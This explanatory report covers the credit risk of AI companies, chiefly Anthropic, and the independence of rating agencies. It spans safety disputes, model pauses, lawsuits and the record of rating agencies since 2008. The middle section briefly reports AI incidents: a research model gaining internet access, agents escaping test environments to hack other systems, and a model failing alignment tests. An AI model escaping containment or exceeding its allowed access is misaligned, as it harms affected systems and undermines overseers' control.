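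Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has already tested whether safety decisions could affect its rating. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company had refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump's order followed in February, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that other customers might delay purchases, leave or demand extra contractual protection.

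The dispute directly threatens one group of customers, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. This is fairly reassuring evidence for lenders that the company can refuse a powerful customer and keep growing. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice for safety, so lenders may see more decisions like this.

The second risk, a catastrophic AI incident, is less likely but could do far more damage. Anthropic warned that such an incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. The company would then have to pay damages out of its own money. If it went bankrupt, people with damage claims would generally rank equally with holders of its unsecured bonds, so each new claim would leave less for the bondholders.

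A company facing large legal claims can lose its investment-grade rating quickly. After the California utility PG&E's equipment was linked to deadly wildfires, it faced claims that it estimated at $30 billion or more. S&P cut its rating from BBB- to B on January 7, 2019, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy 22 days later. Anthropic could pay $30 billion out of the roughly $250 billion it had after the IPO, but by 2029 it may have spent most of that money on computing.

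Smaller failures are more likely. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, saw AI failures mainly as an operational risk that grows as AI agents get access to more real systems. Rolfes listed legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower product launches and lost trust among business customers. Lost trust could be the most expensive of these for Anthropic, because many of its customers can leave at short notice.

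### Which events would stop sales?

Most of the interruptions in late 2026 delayed future products and left existing ones on sale.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Customers could still use its released models. OpenAI presumably still had to pay for much of the computing capacity reserved for training, and the work finished later.

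On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed sales of a new top model by a matter of weeks.

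Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. For now, the suit adds legal costs. It cites warnings by the companies' own leaders. Anthropic had told investors 17 days earlier that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti.

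If the nonprofits won, the companies could probably still sell existing models, but they would lose the growth they need to pay for computing later in the decade. Customers could also move to developers outside the case, including Chinese ones. S&P can lower its governance score for a company that faces unusually many lawsuits compared with its peers. This suit also names most of Anthropic's main US rivals, so it probably wouldn't affect Anthropic's score much.

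**European investigations could lead to a fine or, in the worst case, a stop.** Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will probably be a little over $50 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, roughly what it pays for eight days of computing in the year to September 2027.

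The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would stop sales there. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including the tests in question.

In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that all frontier AI companies be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training. The wait would apply to using the model for research, so the company could presumably sell it in the meantime. But Anthropic's business plan depends on using its models to build better ones, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't.

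A delay that all the companies had to observe would probably hurt Anthropic's credit less than one it chose alone, because customers would have fewer better models to switch to. Anthropic's computing bills would be due on the same dates either way.

### Do fixed payments make it harder to delay a model?

On June 4, the same week Anthropic filed to go public, its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, recommended that the world keep open the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had just suffered real consequences for one of its safety positions. The essay instead asks what will happen once the company is public.

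Debt and computing contracts make it harder to delay a model over safety concerns. A company with few fixed bills loses only some sales if it holds back a model for three months, but one with large fixed bills must also keep paying for its computers. Its managers then have a financial reason to decide that a doubtful test result is good enough.

Suppliers could add to the pressure. Those with non-voting shares can't choose directors, but Zinner notes that their contracts set out when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. AMD, for example, will buy up to another $2.5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips, so slower deployment would delay that money. Zinner adds that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

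The table below roughly estimates how much one quarter's delay might cost Anthropic. The company's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, and it owes an average of $17.7 billion a quarter in the year to September 2027. The first row assumes that, without the delay, revenue would grow by about 11% a quarter, or 50% a year, roughly the pace Anthropic needs to cover its later bills. The other two rows assume it would grow by 47%, as it did in the third quarter.

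| During the quarter's delay | Revenue lost | Share of that quarter's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays flat instead of growing 11% | $1.8 billion | 10% |
| Revenue stays flat instead of growing 47% | $8.0 billion | 45% |
| Revenue falls 20% instead of growing 47% | $11.4 billion | 64% |

Even the worst of these losses is about 4% of the $264 billion Anthropic had to draw on after the IPO. The company would also keep selling its existing models, which cost little to run compared with what they bring in. Money is therefore a weak excuse for rushing out an unsafe model in 2027. (The reserve does include $12.5 billion that Google and AMD had already promised to provide later, so some of it is future funding that arrived early.)

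A delay costs more if Anthropic never makes up the lost time. At 50% annual growth, staying one quarter behind would cost about $40 billion of revenue over three years, or 15% of the reserve. Anthropic could afford that once, but repeated delays would be harder to afford, especially from late 2027, when payments rise to about $29 billion a quarter.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company with huge commitments can still hold back a model. OpenAI did so without money from an IPO, and it says its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases. But the gap lasted only weeks, and many of its largest bills, including the rent in Ohio, hadn't started. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down alone. Fear of losing customers to rivals could explain that reluctance even if Anthropic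 had no debt.

An investment-grade rating could make it easier or harder for a company to delay a model for safety reasons. The rating would help the company borrow to cover a few months of weak sales, but a company at BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, might rush out a model to avoid missing its forecasts and being downgraded to junk. A company that starts at BB+, one notch lower, has no investment-grade rating to protect, so it may find it easier to wait.

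## Can the agencies stay independent under this pressure?

Companies pay for their own credit ratings. If S&P, Moody's or Fitch rates Anthropic, Anthropic will pay for the rating, and insurers and pension funds will use it for free. The company wants a high rating and investors want an accurate one, so the agencies have a conflict of interest even if no banker lobbies them.

### What does a rating cost, and who picks the agency?

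Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies they rated instead, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy to share a rating without paying, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond sales, with a minimum of $67,500 and possible discounts for frequent borrowers.

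At that rate, $50 billion of Anthropic bonds would bring an agency at most $21 million, and probably less because agencies cap their fees. S&P's ratings business takes in billions of dollars a year, so it could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. But an agency that rated all $705 billion of the AI-related debt issued by late November would earn up to $300 million at the same rate.

Choosing which agencies to hire gives a company less power than it seems to for ordinary US bonds. Becker and Milbourn report that Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public, whether or not the company paid. Anthropic would therefore have trouble hiding a bad rating issued by either agency. It could still hire Fitch as well, which in Becker and Milbourn's data rated the same bonds about a fifth of a notch higher on average. A third rating can decide whether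 a bond enters the investment-grade index.

Private ratings make it easier to shop for a high rating. The borrower or its lenders can approach several agencies and use the highest rating, and outsiders never learn what the other agencies concluded.

### What may bankers ask for?

Much of what newspapers call lobbying is a normal part of getting a rating. Banks have teams, often staffed by former rating analysts, that prepare companies for the agencies. These teams may present forecasts, explain contracts that an analyst could misread, and argue that a method suits one kind of business better than another. A company can also pay an agency for a confidential preliminary view of the rating that a planned bond sale or merger would probably lead to. Before publication, the company checks the report for factual errors and can appeal if it has new information.

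A banker acts improperly by offering business or threatening to withdraw it to influence a rating, as does an agency that lets fees affect its analysis or changes its method for one client. In 2022 S&P paid a $20 million penalty over a 2017 mortgage deal. It had given the issuer preliminary feedback that contained a mistake, and its sales staff then pressed the analysts to stick to that feedback. Even a legitimate preliminary view can create pressure, because the client will be angry if the final rating is worse.

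Published accounts of the talks about OpenAI and Anthropic mention arguments about revenue, cash and demand, but no threats or offers. However, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs bring the agencies a lot of other business, so the banks may not need to make a threat or offer explicit.

### What did the inquiries into the mortgage boom find?

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The three main agencies issued about 98% of all ratings by some counts, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Senator Carl Levin told a hearing that their combined revenue had doubled between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year (*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2010).

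The subcommittee read hundreds of thousands of internal documents from Moody's and S&P. Its press release, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), gives the main results:

- The agencies later cut over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 to junk.
- They earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which repackaged such securities.
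- Staff delayed stricter criteria to "massage the … numbers to preserve market share", in the words of one email.

The subcommittee formally found that the "need to accommodate investment bankers bringing in business" affected ratings, and that both agencies had built better models by 2006 but didn't use them to recheck the securities they had already rated. It also blamed the rules that let insurers, pension funds and others hold only highly rated assets, because those rules made an inflated rating valuable. Such rules are a large part of why the bankers want a BBB- rating for Anthropic.

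A separate inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. It called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", as quoted by Calculated Risk (2011).

### Do agencies also favor ordinary companies?

The agencies have argued that their mistakes were limited to complicated mortgage products. Researchers have tested this claim on the ratings of ordinary companies and mostly found bias there too, but less of it.

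Becker and Milbourn studied how Fitch's growth into a serious competitor affected credit ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose by 14 percentage points, S&P and Moody's ratings rose by about 0.19 notches on average, as if one company in five had moved up a notch. With stricter controls, the figure was one in nine. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times where it was high.

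The effect was stronger for companies with more debt. Becker and Milbourn argue that agencies protect their reputations because a good reputation brings future profits, and that competition shrinks those profits. They add that a temporary boom could increase the temptation to risk that reputation, because current fees are then large compared with future ones.

Other researchers disagree about the effect of competition. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to control for such industry effects and found no link between Fitch's share and rating levels. An earlier study by Covitz and Harrison, covering 1997 to 2002, found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P. Pressure from regulators may also help. *Does competition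 improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that it weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025), the study most relevant to Anthropic, looks at loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. When the cost of a downgrade to the borrower was one standard deviation higher, agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade it in any given quarter, which suggests that they take their clients' interests into account. The effect was stronger for potentially more profitable clients, and it held even when a crash in commodity prices had made a borrower's troubles obvious.

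Anthropic's $15 billion credit line is a loan of this kind. If Anthropic drew all of it, each notch between A and BBB- would be worth about $19 million a year on average. The median downgrade in the study cost $520,000. (Anthropic is also far bigger than most companies, so it would feel $19 million less.)

A bias of 0.19 notches makes no practical difference to most companies, but it can decide whether a company on the border between BB+ and BBB- is rated investment grade. S&P's method could put Anthropic on that border. Herpfer and Maturana's results also suggest that the agencies could give Anthropic a fair rating at first and then be slow to lower it.

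### Are private ratings more generous?

Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that US insurers use, according to SEC figures in the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Insurance regulators at the NAIC could check some of these ratings against their own analysts' assessments of the same securities.

In a review of 109 securities that insurers had moved from the NAIC's assessment to a private rating in 2023, about 97% got a better grade, ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reported that the average improvement was 2.74 notches (3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones) and that 17 securities went from junk to investment grade.

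These numbers probably exaggerate the typical gap. An insurer has little reason to get a private rating that is worse than the one it already has, so the sample leaves out most cases where the private agency was stricter. The NAIC took the report off its website in May 2025 for further editing, saying readers could misconstrue the information (NAIC 2025). When Fitch cited the report anyway, KBRA accused Fitch of trying to win business with a false story. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Both agencies compete for this work, so neither is neutral.

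Two studies from 2026 used larger samples:

| Study | What it compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC | Private ratings and the regulators' own grades | 2.74 notches |
| Columbia Business School | Write-downs on privately and publicly rated bonds | 2.5 to 3.3 notches |
| Chicago Fed | Defaults on privately and publicly rated bonds | 1 notch, or 3 among investment-grade bonds |

The Columbia study, by Li, Oh and Ricciardi, found that insurers were twice as likely to write down privately rated bonds as public ones with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often, Institutional Investor reported. In a reply published by KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) point out that a write-down is an accounting decision and may not mean a default, and that the data don't show which agency rated each bond. They also say the best evidence comes from junk bonds, which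 are only about 10% of the privately rated total.

The last objection looks weaker since September, when Drexler and Polacek (2026) published their Chicago Fed study, *Market Knows Best*. They counted defaults and found the larger gap among investment-grade bonds. Their study also supports part of the industry's case: privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable public ones, but a substantial part of that compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, which a rating isn't supposed to measure.

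If KBRA's BB+ for Anthropic were one to three notches too generous, the right rating would be between BB and B+. But none of these studies singles out KBRA, and it didn't give the one extra notch, to investment grade, that would have pleased its client most.

### What did the rules after 2008 change?

The SEC and Congress separated rating analysts from the business of selling ratings. Under SEC rules, staff who work on a rating can't discuss its fee, sales considerations can't influence the rating, and an agency can't rate a security it helped design. If an analyst leaves to work for a company or bank involved in a recent rating, the agency must review that rating. Agencies also have to publish their default records in a standard form, and an SEC office examines each registered agency every year. S&P later paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's about $860 million to settle government claims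 over their mortgage ratings.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, as NAIC's *Rating Agencies* explains. State insurance rules still use them. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the act did little about the main conflict of interest, because rated companies still pay the agencies that rate them. Congress considered having an independent board choose the rating agency for complex securities, but the SEC never set one up, and the board wouldn't have covered companies such as Anthropic. The law still bars the SEC from regulating how rating agencies reach their opinions.

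It isn't clear that the reforms reduced the bias. Herpfer and Maturana found that reluctance to downgrade stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, with no improvement after the settlements.

In 2026, insurance regulators' analysts gained the power to ask for a rating to be set aside for capital purposes, but only if it is at least three notches away from their own view, according to the NAIC. A BBB- that should have been BB+ is one notch off, so regulators couldn't use this power against it.

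The NAIC is also planning a way to assess the agencies. In August, Hilton (2026) reported in *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* that it had received about 90 pages of comments, many of them critical. Fitch wanted regulators to judge agencies by their default records. S&P warned that pushing agencies toward similar ratings could cause "herd behavior". Both have a point, but default records are little help with a new industry because hardly any of its companies have had time to default.

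### Is this the mortgage boom again?

GlobalCapital argued in September that the agencies face a test of credibility much like the one they failed before 2008. Investors are again pouring money into something new, and powerful people want good ratings for it. GlobalCapital expected the agencies to come under heavy pressure to replace free cash flow and debt ratios with measures that suit AI companies better. It also admitted that it had written glowingly about CDOs in January 2007.

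GlobalCapital saw a big difference from the mortgage boom in how widely the risks of AI spending are discussed. Thousands of commentators have written about them, whereas few people raised the alarm about mortgages because that boom built up slowly from products with a safe record. The publicity should make mistakes less likely, and the agencies couldn't claim afterward that they hadn't known the risks. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The Senate subcommittee found that Moody's and S&P also knew about mortgage fraud and unsustainable house prices, and failed to build them properly into their models.

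Another difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, not mortgage securities. The AAA ratings on mortgage securities relied on models that assumed most borrowers wouldn't default together, and that one mistake affected thousands of securities. A company's rating depends on accounts and contracts that outsiders can check, at least after an IPO. One bad company rating also does less damage, although OpenAI's suppliers would suffer too if it failed.

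AI companies also use complex securities. GlobalCapital pointed to AAA ratings on some data center deals, including one backed by a single redeveloped building in Illinois. These deals look much more like the complex securities of 2007 than an Anthropic bond would.

The telecom bust of 2001 and 2002 may be a better comparison for the companies themselves. A writer in The Information recalled meeting rating analysts who were still optimistic about equipment makers such as Lucent after the bust had begun. WorldCom, a telephone company with about $30 billion of bonds, kept its investment-grade ratings until May 2002 and filed for bankruptcy in July. It had fraudulently hidden billions of dollars of costs, which explains much of the agencies' mistake. But the agencies had also accepted forecasts of internet traffic that justified building far more network than customers needed.

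### Could the agencies be too strict?

Ratings that are too low also do harm. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014) found that a US company with the same finances would have been rated about three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985, although defaults hadn't risen to justify it. The companies most affected borrowed less and grew more slowly. Investors noticed and charged them less interest than their ratings implied, which partly offset the harm.

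Fear of blame can make ratings lower without making them more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. GlobalCapital describes the same incentive for agencies rating Anthropic and OpenAI, since an agency will be blamed if it grants investment grade and turns out to be wrong, but won't be thanked for refusing.

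This caution affects new businesses most, because an analyst who wants years of results will give a good young company a low rating along with the bad ones. Still, an agency can correct a rating that was too low by upgrading the company, while downgrading a company it rated too high won't recover the money insurers and pension funds have lost.

### Have the agencies been lenient in 2026?

The record so far is mixed. SpaceX is the best evidence of leniency, since all three agencies gave it investment-grade ratings within days of its listing and its bonds soon traded like a BB company's. Anthropic's only rating is a BB+ from KBRA. S&P cut the rating of Oracle, a large client, but left it one notch above junk, which could be read as either independence or leniency.

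S&P showed in late 2025 that it could annoy a powerful company when it gave its worst possible score to Tether, the largest cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Tether's chief executive called the score "a badge of honor". But Tether presumably matters less to S&P's income than a large bond issuer does, so S&P risked less by offending it.

SpaceX may be a harder test in 2027 and 2028, when S&P expects the company's cash deficits to grow sharply. If SpaceX falls behind its forecasts, the agencies will have to decide whether to downgrade a client that still has a lot of bonds to sell.
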